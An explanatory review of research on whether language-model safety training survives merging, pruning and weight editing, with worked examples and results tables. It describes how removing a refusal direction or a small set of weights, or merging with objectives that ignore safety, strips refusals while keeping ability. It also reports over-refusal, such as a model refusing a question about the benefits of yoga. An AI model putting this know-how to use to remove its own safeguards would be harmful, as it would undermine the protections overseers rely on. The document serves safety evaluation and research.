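# Whether Safety Training Survives Merging, Pruning and Editing of a Model's Weights

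## What do merging, pruning and editing change in a safety-trained model?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output. It does this by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. Developers and hobbyists often change those weights later without further training. They blend several models into one (merging), delete weights to save memory (pruning), or alter a single stored fact (knowledge editing). Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that any such change can compromise safety training, because its effects are stored only in the weights. The amount of damage depends partly on how the weights encode safety, which researchers disagree about.

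### Weights, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each token by itself. Both blocks add their output to the token's list, so the list is a running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token.

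The numbers in this running total are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt, while its weights stay the same. Each layer has several tables of weights, called weight matrices, and most of its computation consists of multiplying activations by these matrices. For example, suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the activations are (3, 1). The first output is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 and the second is 0×3 + 1×1 = 1. Changing the weight 2 to zero lowers the first output to 3, which changes the input to every later layer.

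The word "neuron" causes some confusion in this literature. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a whole row or column of a matrix. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a single number, which most people would call a weight.

### From base model to aligned model

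A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, and it rarely refuses anything. Developers usually turn it into an aligned model in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on prompts with good answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. In preference training, they use two answers to the same prompt and adjust the weights to favour the better one.

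*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes its safety-training data in unusual detail. Only about a tenth of the fine-tuning mix was refusals of harmful requests. Another 16% was helpful answers to harmless requests, many of them worded much like the harmful ones, and the rest was general instruction-following. The similar wording matters because a model that sees short, blunt requests paired almost entirely with refusals may learn to refuse any request phrased that way. The preference step then used pairs of answers, ranking refusals higher for harmful prompts and helpful answers higher for harmless ones. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs used for Apertus, an open Swiss model, concerned harmful prompts, because by then the model never complied with most harmful prompts and so gave no bad answer to pair with a refusal.

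The share of multilingual harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 12.2% in the Apertus base model to 1.4% after fine-tuning and 0.1% after preference training. Over the same stages, over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, rose from 2.1% to 15.0% and then to 23.7% on a standard test.

Safety-trained models also differ greatly before anyone merges, prunes or edits them, depending on how they were trained. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models in several ways. Their Llama-3.1-8B (Meta's open model with 8 billion weights) gave harmful answers to 65.5% of one set of harmful prompts before training, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after a form of preference training. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the preference run needed paired answers and so used a somewhat different set of examples.

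### Three ways of changing the weights

Merging combines the weights of several models into one model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The simplest version averages each weight with its counterpart. The models must share an architecture, and averaging works best when they were all fine-tuned from the same trained model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so the variants stay in one region of low error and averages of their weights tend to work too. Two networks trained separately from scratch may represent the same feature in different positions, so averaging them usually produces a broken model.

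Merging appeals to people mostly because it is cheap. It needs no training run, and free toolkits such as MergeKit handle the arithmetic. Merged models have also reached the top of public leaderboards. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support models, averaging a specialist with the model it came from recovered performance outside the specialist's own tasks. Among models with at least 4 billion weights, averaging lowered scores on the tasks the specialist was trained for by at most 2.6 points.

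Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero or removes whole components so that the model uses less memory or runs faster, which helps people with limited hardware. Many methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and remove the weights that seem to matter least for processing that text.

Knowledge editing makes a small computed change to the weights that is meant to alter one fact, such as who holds a political office, and nothing else. It is attractive because retraining a large model to fix one outdated answer is slow and expensive.

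Unlike merging, pruning and editing, further training learns from examples. The developer runs the model on them, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it and repeats. This can erode safety too, even when the examples are harmless. But if the developer includes refusals among the examples, a model that stops refusing has a larger error, and training adjusts the weights back towards refusing. Merging by plain averaging uses no examples. Pruning uses only its calibration data, and editing uses only the fact being changed and any other knowledge the designer chose to preserve. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes that the standard merging methods optimize for keeping task skills and limiting interference, not for alignment. Unless someone adds a check, merging, pruning and editing can all remove refusals without anyone noticing.

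### Task vectors

Much of the work on merging relies on an idea from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, and the result is a task vector, a record of how far and in which direction each weight moved. Adding, subtracting or scaling such vectors is task arithmetic:

new weights = starting weights + λ × task vector

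Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 gives weights halfway between the original and fine-tuned models, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

Suppose two teams start with the same base model, which has only four weights. One team trains it for safety and the other trains it on medicine.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
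| Base model | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Aligned model | 2.5 | −1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safety task vector | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Medical model | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Medical task vector | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Average of aligned and medical models | 2 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Averaging the two models is the same as adding half of each task vector to the base. The first weight returns to its base value because the two changes cancel. The third keeps half of its safety change. The fourth keeps most of its shift because both changes point the same way. Whether the averaged model still refuses depends on which of these weights were needed for refusal, and we can't tell that from the arithmetic.

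If the medical team had started from the aligned model instead, both parents would contain the full safety change, and averaging would damage it less. In real cases, the "safety task vector", which is the difference between an aligned model and its base, usually also includes everything else the model learned in the same period, especially how to follow instructions.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic replies fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%. So the direction of a change can matter far more than its size, at least for this behaviour in this model, which had never had modern safety training.

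### Low-rank updates

Some changes to a weight matrix are simple even though they alter many weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. For example, multiplying the row (3, 0, 1) by 1, 2 and −1 gives a matrix with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (−3, 0, −1). Every row is a multiple of the same pattern, so the rank is one, and six numbers (the original row and the three multipliers) can describe all nine entries.

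The saving grows quickly with the size of the matrix. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one change to it takes 24,576 numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a popular fine-tuning method based on this saving. The method leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, so the new matrix is W + BA. On GPT-3, which has matrices of that size, a rank of one or two could suffice. Users can then add the update to the weights permanently. The update has low rank, but the resulting matrix may still have full rank, as *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) notes.

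"A small part of the weights" can mean two things that are easily confused. A sparse change alters only a few entries of a weight matrix, while a low-rank change may alter every entry, but only in a few coordinated patterns. The directions in which a low-rank change can act form a subspace, so a claim that safety is located in a small subspace differs from a claim that it is located in a small set of weights.

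### The refusal direction

A third notion of smallness concerns activations. Researchers average a model's activations at some layer over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is called the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, used 450 requests of each kind. If the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (3, 0), so the two averages would differ only in the first number. In a real model, each average is a list of thousands of numbers, and the two typically differ in many of them.

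In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that a single direction in a model's activations causally affects whether the model refuses a request. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

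The refusal direction is a pattern in the running total, and every attention and feed-forward block in every layer adds to that total. Thousands of weights in dozens of matrices may each contribute a little to the same direction, so finding the direction doesn't show that refusal occupies one small spot in the weights. One weight early in the model can also affect many directions in later layers.

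Refusal also depends on more than the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found separate directions in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. Their cosine similarity was 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A change to the weights might therefore stop a model from refusing requests that it still represents as harmful.

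### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a small set of weights or directions carries a model's safety training, and that the model can lose them while keeping its other abilities. The best-known evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who isolated about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models and found that removing them broke refusals but only mildly reduced ability. More recently, in *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) treated this sparsity as the weakness to repair.

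The other hypothesis is that safety is spread through the model and entangled with ability. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. Wei and colleagues themselves make an intuitive case for this view. Refusing a request for the steps of a fraud depends heavily on ordinary competence, because the model has to understand that someone is asking for steps, recognize that fraud is illegal, and compose a sensible reply.

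Li and colleagues argue that for the first hypothesis to be of practical use, changing the supposed safety region should change safety behaviour without affecting other abilities, and different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same region. A single successful removal experiment cannot establish the last condition.

The hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| | Small and separable | Spread and entangled |
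|---|---|---|
| Random damage | Refusal and ability can fail at different points; light damage may miss a very small region | Refusal and ability decline together |
| Targeted damage | Removing the right weights ends refusals and spares ability | Any removal that ends refusals also costs ability |
| Merging | The outcome turns on a few weights; protecting them preserves safety | Safety fades with the aligned model's share of the merge; protecting a few weights helps little |

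Random damage is the least informative of these. When Wei and colleagues zeroed weights at random, accuracy and safety both fell, but random zeroing removes the same proportion of any sizeable region, so that result is consistent with the first hypothesis. Targeted damage distinguishes the two hypotheses much better. Merging is harder to interpret because it is neither random nor aimed at safety, and the models being combined may have had different amounts of safety training.

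Refusal might also depend on only a few weights, but ones that general ability needs too. The answer may vary from model to model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attention head had the dominant effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning, while after preference training the effect was spread across feed-forward blocks. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, both methods spread the effect fairly evenly.

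## How is it measured whether safety has survived?

To test whether a weight change has damaged safety, researchers usually send the same harmful requests to the model before and after the change and compare how often it refuses. A drop in refusals is hard to interpret by itself, because changing the weights can also damage the model's ability to write. A model that can no longer produce a sentence will neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it.

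### Refusals, harmful answers and broken text

A reply to a harmful request may be a coherent refusal, a coherent harmful answer, or broken text, such as one word repeated over and over. If pruning lowers a model's refusal rate from 95% to 40% and the new replies are usable instructions, the model has kept its ability, which fits the view that safety depends on a small, separable part of the model. If the new replies are gibberish, the model has lost its ability too, and the drop in refusals doesn't support that view.

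Some replies fall between refusal and compliance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes models that researchers pruned to make them less harmful. The pruned models' replies often had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable detail. One model, asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, wrote a condemnation of it.

Recording more than one label per reply therefore helps. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters judged separately whether each reply gave meaningful help, whether it refused, and whether it was coherent. Researchers compressing vision-language models have also counted broken output separately. Many studies, though, report only an attack success rate, whose meaning depends on who or what scores the replies.

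### Keyword matching and judge models

The method that takes the least computation is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a successful attack if it has at least 10 characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and isn't an error message or a block from the model's provider. The alternative is to give the request and the reply to a second language model, called a judge model, which classifies whether the reply complied.

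Here is an invented example, in which a heavily pruned model replies to 100 harmful requests:

| Type of reply | Actual number | Counted as successful attacks by keywords | Counted as successful attacks by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent refusal | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Coherent harmful answer | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Broken text | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 62% | 7% |

Safety appears to collapse under keyword matching, but most of the 62 responses this method counts as harmful are gibberish. Three others are refusals with unusual wording, and the method misses a harmful answer that opens with an apology. The judge model's estimate is much closer to the true rate, but it misses four of the ten harmful answers.

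Real scoring methods make the same kinds of error. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested several on human-labelled replies from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals. Matching refusal phrases at the start of a reply counted every incoherent reply as a successful attack. Three small judge models never made this mistake, but on average they missed 62% of the replies that substantively fulfilled a harmful request. The judge based on Google's Gemma missed only 30% of these replies, but it counted 38% of generic refusals as successful attacks.

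Davis and colleagues also scored three models after a weight change that suppresses the refusal direction. For the Qwen model, phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 88% and judge-model scoring gave 12%, so whether safety training seems nearly gone or mostly intact depends on the scoring method. The true rate may well be between the two, because the judges missed many harmful answers elsewhere in the study.

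Larger judges can do much better. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six scoring methods with the majority vote of three experts on 200 replies to adversarial prompts, plus 100 harmless examples:

| Scoring method | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
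| Llama-3-70B with a tailored prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Even an accurate judge needs a definition of success, and the definitions differ. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score how useful a reply would be to the person asking:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. On 1,361 replies, StrongREJECT's rubric differed from human labels by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for keyword matching. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead counts any clear attempt as a success, even malicious code that doesn't run, to measure safety separately from ability. A damaged model that agrees to everything but writes useless instructions therefore looks unsafe under HarmBench's definition and fairly safe under StrongREJECT's. A StrongREJECT score that falls after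 pruning may only mean that the model has become less capable.

A judge that works well on the original model may do worse on the modified one. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that judges could miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful replies when the style of the replies changed. A merge that changes a model's tone could therefore seem to change its safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that judges can give different verdicts when run twice on the same task, and that a judge that agrees closely with people may still be affected by superficial features.

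*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for automatic judges. Compared against 6,642 human labels, four judges performed little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model under test. But people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The result therefore reflects the judges' accuracy on disputed cases more than on a typical batch of replies.

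Researchers can reasonably check an automated judge by having people read a sample of replies from both the original and the modified model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five of its errors were safe replies that it had called harmful, so the reported attack success rates are probably too high.

Test settings need to stay the same too. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum reply length alone, which earlier papers had not standardized, could change keyword-based success rates by up to 30%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) warns that inconsistent protocols add bias and noise, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

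### Plain, adversarial and harmless requests

A plain request asks outright for something harmful. An adversarial request, or jailbreak, tries to get around the refusal, for example with role-play, persuasion or strings of odd characters. A model can refuse the plain version and answer the adversarial one. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, all of which normally refused their requests. When the researchers used the most effective of 37 jailbreaks for each request, the models' average scores were between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1.

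Testing with plain requests can therefore miss partial damage. If a model refuses all of them by a wide margin, a weight change might remove most of that margin without changing the score. Testing with a single jailbreak isn't enough either. Across 18 attack methods and 33 models, Mazeika and colleagues found that every attack failed against at least one model and every model was weak against at least one attack.

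Harmless requests are used to test for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses requests it should answer. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Chao and colleagues pair each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless one is for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse both. The modified model's over-refusal should be compared with the original model's, which may already be high, as it was for Apertus.

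### What the common test sets contain

Much of the literature uses three sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | Contents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests written by a language model | Repetitive, sometimes oddly worded, and often answerable by web search |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours: 200 standard requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 with supporting context and 110 with images | Half of the text-only requests are the standard kind, modelled partly on AdvBench |
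| StrongREJECT | 313 requests in six categories, with answers that a grader can check | Small, and tied to what AI providers prohibited when its creators chose the requests |

Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520. A model that stops refusing one of these will probably stop refusing many of the others, so the full set is less informative than 520 unrelated requests would be. One HarmBench researcher used a search engine to look for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and found them for half. The same researcher found no answers to 20 HarmBench requests that came with supporting context.

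The sets also overlap. About 10% of StrongREJECT and 18% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench come from AdvBench, so good results on several sets aren't fully independent evidence of safety.

### Small samples and hidden flips

Suppose a merged model answers none of 100 harmful requests. Its true attack success rate, over all requests of that kind, could still be above zero. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of rates compatible with such a result. When there are no successes in *n* trials, the range starts at zero and its upper end is

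z² / (n + z²)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 100 requests, this gives 3.84 / 103.84, or about 3.7%. A service that received a million such requests could be answering tens of thousands of them. Bringing the upper end below 1% takes 381 requests without a failure, and bringing it below 0.1% takes more than 3,800. Even these figures assume that the requests are a random, independent sample and that the scoring is correct.

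Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests before a merge. Afterwards it refuses ten of those 20 but answers ten that it used to refuse. The attack success rate is 20% both times, although a fifth of the replies have flipped. Only comparing the replies prompt by prompt, before and after the merge, reveals this.

Pairing the prompts also makes a real shift easier to detect. If 12 of 100 replies become unsafe and 2 become safe, the unsafe rate rises from 20% to 30%. Between two unrelated samples of 100, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. But if flips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would appear only about 1.3% of the time. If the model picks its words at random, some replies will flip without any change to the weights, so researchers should also run the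 original model twice.

Flips of this kind are common after quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests of social bias. Even where the average bias score didn't change significantly, 21% of answers on a multi-turn conversation test flipped between biased and unbiased, as did 13–14% on two multiple-choice tests.

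The 21% figure may be too high because it relies on Llama Guard 3 to label free-text replies. When people checked its labels on five other sets of free-text replies, they found that in three sets only 40–55% of the changes it flagged were real. The multiple-choice figures are more reliable because the researchers read the chosen option from the model's probabilities. The researchers had switched off random word choice, so it explains neither result.

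The flips affected some groups more than others. Across all models, Hua and colleagues found that biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. In individual quantized models, biased answers fell by as much as 14.1% for short people and rose by as much as 18.6% for men.

Refusals of blatantly harmful requests may be more stable than this. Answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to flip when the original model was unsure of them than when it was confident. On a test where the models were almost certain that the answer was "can't tell", fewer than 1% of answers flipped. If a model is equally certain about refusing a request, rounding its weights may rarely change the outcome, and most flips would occur on borderline requests.

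### Properties other than refusal

Besides refusal, researchers most often test compressed models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. These can change separately, and general measures of quality may not reveal the changes. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used questions that don't give enough information to pick a person, so the right answer is "unknown". After they removed half the weights of Mistral-7B with a common pruning method, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%.

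Broken models distort these tests differently from refusal tests. Each question has three options, so a model that guesses picks the stereotyped one about a third of the time. Random pruning raised Gemma-2-9B's share of stereotyped answers from 6.5% to roughly that level, which looks like a large increase in bias, but the model could no longer process the question. Rath and Maliakkal calculate the share from readable answers only, so completely garbled replies don't affect the score, whereas keyword matching would count them as successful attacks.

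Toxicity scores don't measure refusal either, because a model can give dangerous advice politely. *SORRY-Bench* compared Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, with human judgments of whether models had complied with unsafe requests. Agreement was 1.1%, on a scale where random guessing scores about zero.

Researchers rarely test safety in long conversations, in languages other than English, or in models that act as agents by using software. Most of the tests above consist of one English request and one scored final reply. A weight change could leave those replies unchanged and still affect what the model does twenty steps into a task. Short tests have already missed side effects of edits to single facts.

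## What happens when a safe model is merged with a less safe one?

The merged model's safety usually falls between that of its parents, but it can be less safe than all of them. The result depends heavily on how much of each parent goes into the merge, and standard methods choose those amounts only to improve skill.

### Averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP

Linear averaging multiplies each model's weights by a share and adds the results:

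merged weights = w₁ × model 1 + w₂ × model 2 + …

The shares w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Task arithmetic starts from a reference model instead, and adds a scaled task vector for each of the others:

merged weights = reference + λ₁ × task vector 1 + λ₂ × task vector 2 + …

Each task vector is a model minus the reference, so the formula can be rearranged:

merged weights = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂ − …) × reference + λ₁ × model 1 + λ₂ × model 2 + …

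If the λs add up to 1, the reference cancels out and task arithmetic is the same as linear averaging. If they add up to less than 1, some of the reference remains. If they add up to more, its share is negative, so the merge moves away from it.

In the earlier example of four weights, adding both task vectors to the base at full strength (λ = 1 for each) gives 2, −0.8, 0.4 and 1.6. The third weight keeps its whole safety change instead of half. But adding task vectors can also push a weight outside the range between the two models' values. The fourth weight ends up at 1.6, lower than in the aligned model (2) or the medical model (2.6), because both changes reduced it.

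SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, combines two models at a time. Each model's weights can be pictured as an arrow from the same starting point. Averaging moves along the straight line between the two tips, so the merged arrow is a little shorter. SLERP avoids this shortening by following the arc between them.

For two variants of one model, merging along a straight line gives almost the same result as merging along an arc. When the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors exceeds 0.9995, MergeKit treats them as parallel and averages them. Even at that threshold, the vector halfway along the straight line is only about 0.01% shorter than the one halfway along the arc. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged the same two models both ways, and the merged models refused 81.1% and 81.2% of adversarial prompts.

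Two other common methods, TIES and DARE, discard part of each task vector before adding the rest.

### Does one bad model spoil the bunch?

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged general chat models that had safety training with less safe specialist models. They paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2-7B, a science and maths model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model.

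Hammoud and colleagues measured safety by sending each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset. The safety filter Llama Guard 2 labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and a model's score is the share of its replies labelled safe. With this many prompts, the score's sampling error is at most about 2.4 percentage points either way. The researchers treat replies labelled safe as refusals, although an evasive or garbled reply could also get that label. They didn't test whether the merged models refused harmless requests.

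One way to choose the merging weights was a grid search, which tried a fixed list of settings and kept the merge with the highest accuracy on the specialist's subject. Another was an evolutionary search, which tried a batch of settings, generated new ones close to the best of them, and repeated this. In its ordinary form, the evolutionary search used only domain data, meaning questions on the specialist's subject that the parent models had written and answered.

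The safety-aware version added 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal from one of the parents. It then looked for the settings that gave the lowest total error:

total error = error on refusals + α × error on domain questions

Hammoud and colleagues set α to 0.3, so errors on refusals counted about three times as much. The results for TIES and SLERP were:

| | Mistral + MAmmoTH: safe replies | Science accuracy | Llama + OpenBioLLM: safe replies | Biomedical accuracy |
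|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| Specialist alone | 64.8% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| Average of the two parents' scores | 78.2% | 51.4% | 73.1% | 70.4% |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES, evolutionary search, domain data only | 61.6% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES, evolutionary search with safety data | 78.1% | 54.2% | 96.0% | 73.6% |
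| SLERP, grid search | 75.1% | 53.7% | 82.3% | 74.1% |
| SLERP, evolutionary search, domain data only | 71.9% | 52.9% | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| SLERP, evolutionary search with safety data | 77.6% | 54.0% | 90.7% | 74.2% |

DARE-TIES, which combines the two discarding methods, scored within about a point of TIES throughout. A fourth method, LM-Cocktail, sets each parent's share from its error on a few sample questions. It gave 72.5% and 92.6% without safety data, and 74.4% and 94.1% with it.

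The subtitle is right in the weak sense that all 22 two-model merges were less safe than the chat model that went into them, although the best Llama merges came within two points of it. Most of the results contradict the stronger reading, that a merge becomes about as unsafe as its worst parent. Without safety data, all seven Llama merges were safer than the average of their parents, even though OpenBioLLM was the least safe model in the study. All seven Mistral merges were less safe than their parents' average, and two were less safe than MAmmoTH.

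It isn't clear why the Llama pair did so much better. The published tables omit the share of each parent in the merges that the searches found, so the 89.3% merge could be mostly Llama or an even mixture that kept Llama's refusals.

### The goal of the search

The effect of the search's goal was much clearer when three models were merged. Hammoud and colleagues combined Mistral (91.6% safe in this run), the maths model WizardMath (80.0%) and MAmmoTH (65.0%). With TIES, a grid search produced a merge that was 76.5% safe, slightly below the parents' average of 78.9%. The evolutionary search with domain data alone produced one that was 49.1% safe, 16 points below the least safe parent. Adding safety data to the same search raised this to 76.6%. DARE-TIES followed a similar pattern, with 72.8% for the grid search, 48.3% for domain data alone and 81.1% with safety data added.

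The same parents and merging method gave results more than 27 points apart, depending on the search's objective. Merging itself still reduced safety, since even the safety-aware TIES merge was 15 points less safe than Mistral.

Giving up safety in the search didn't produce a more capable model. The unsafe merge scored 56.2% on the science test ARC and 73.2% on the reasoning test WinoGrande, while the safety-aware merge scored 59.6% and 75.2%.

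Part of the problem was the quality of the domain questions. For the Llama pair, Hammoud and colleagues replaced the model-written questions with real ones from existing tests. The domain-only merge rose from 79.8% to 89.7% safe and became slightly more accurate, while the safety-aware merge rose only from 96.0% to 96.2% safe. Better questions about biology and medicine therefore closed more than half of the safety gap between the two merges, although none was meant to test safety.

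Including safety data isn't enough if the search gives it too little importance. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 lowered the Llama merge to 88.9% safe without improving its accuracy. The amount of safety data mattered less. Merges using 200, 500 and 1,000 examples were 95.6%, 93.0% and 96.0% safe, so chance variation in the search may account for about three points.

The safety-aware scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals that the search learned from and graded the finished merges. The search could partly learn what this classifier accepts.

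Task arithmetic suggests one way in which a merge could become less safe than every parent. Hammoud and colleagues used the aligned chat model as the reference. Suppose two specialists were trained from the original base model and never had safety training. Each one's task vector then contains its new skills *minus* the chat model's safety change, so adding it removes some safety. The merge keeps this fraction of the safety change:

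1 − λ₁ − λ₂

With both λs at 0.4, a fifth of the change from safety training is left. With both at 0.7, the fraction is −0.4, so the merge has moved past the base model in the direction opposite to safety training. The specialists in the experiment did have some safety, however, and without the final λs we can't tell whether their merge also moved past the base model.

A merge made outside the laboratory did just as badly. It combined seven Mistral models with DARE and had been downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Hammoud and colleagues found that the original models were between 61.8% and 93.0% safe, with an average of 77.5%, while the merge scored 53.0%. They saw no consistent gain in ability to offset the loss. Nobody has reported how the merge's creator chose the weights, so it is unclear whether choosing them to maximize ability caused the drop in safety.

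### Eight parents and a second safety test

More recent work confirms that the goal matters, but also shows that a search can raise a safety score without making the model safer in general. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) merged eight specialists trained from Gemma-2-9B, and another eight trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Before merging, only the safety specialist and one of the two instruction-following models in each group did well on HarmBench. In the Gemma group, these two scored 75.6 and 72.5 out of 100, while the other six scored between 3.4 and 35.0.

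A plain average of all eight Gemma models scored 43.8, well above the parents' mean of 28.7. The Llama average scored 21.9, just below the parents' mean of 23.4. In the two-model merges, too, one family scored above its parents' mean and the other slightly below.

Jeong and colleagues then ran evolutionary searches in which safety was one of five equally weighted goals. They used HarmBench for the search and kept WildGuardTest, a different set of harmful prompts, for checking the results:

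| | HarmBench (used in the search) | WildGuardTest (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma safety specialist | 75.6 | 62.5 |
| Gemma instruction-following model | 72.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemma merge after the search | 94.3 | 57.0 |
| Llama safety specialist | 54.7 | 46.1 |
| Llama instruction-following model | 71.6 | 78.9 |
| Llama merge after the search | 90.8 | 52.7 |

The merges beat every parent by a wide margin on the test used in the search. On the held-out test, the Gemma merge was less safe than either of its two strong parents, and the Llama merge scored 26 points below its safest parent. The two tests contain different kinds of prompts, so some difference is normal, but the parents' scores changed far less than the merges' did. Anyone who uses a safety test to choose merging weights needs a second test to check the result.

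A merged model can also keep a high safety score while losing other abilities. When Jeong and colleagues multiplied all the λs by three for one Llama merge, its HarmBench score stayed at about 81, but its maths score fell from 74.5 to 0.9 and its coding score fell from 57.2 to zero.

Merges that refused more harmful requests sometimes also refused more harmless ones. The Llama merge that did best on the held-out safety test refused 75.6% of harmful prompts and 16.3% of harmless ones. The evolutionary merge in the table refused 52.7% of harmful prompts and 3.3% of harmless ones.

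Jeong and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict the best mixture if safety counted for less. For Gemma, the safety specialist's share fell from 26% to 3% when safety had a quarter of its original importance, and to zero when safety didn't count at all. For Llama, the share was already zero at half the original importance. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) points out that selecting models one by one for accuracy can also exclude the safety specialist and so lose refusals.

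### When the safer model dominates

Merging a safe model with one that almost never refuses doesn't always weaken refusals much. Choudhary and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One, trained to refuse jailbreaks, refused 88.0% of adversarial prompts. The other, trained to rate how harmful medical prompts are, refused 0.8%. They then merged the two in equal proportions with four different methods, and the resulting models refused between 81% and 85%. The merged models rated harm with at most 12.9% accuracy, down from 77.0% for the model trained to do it.

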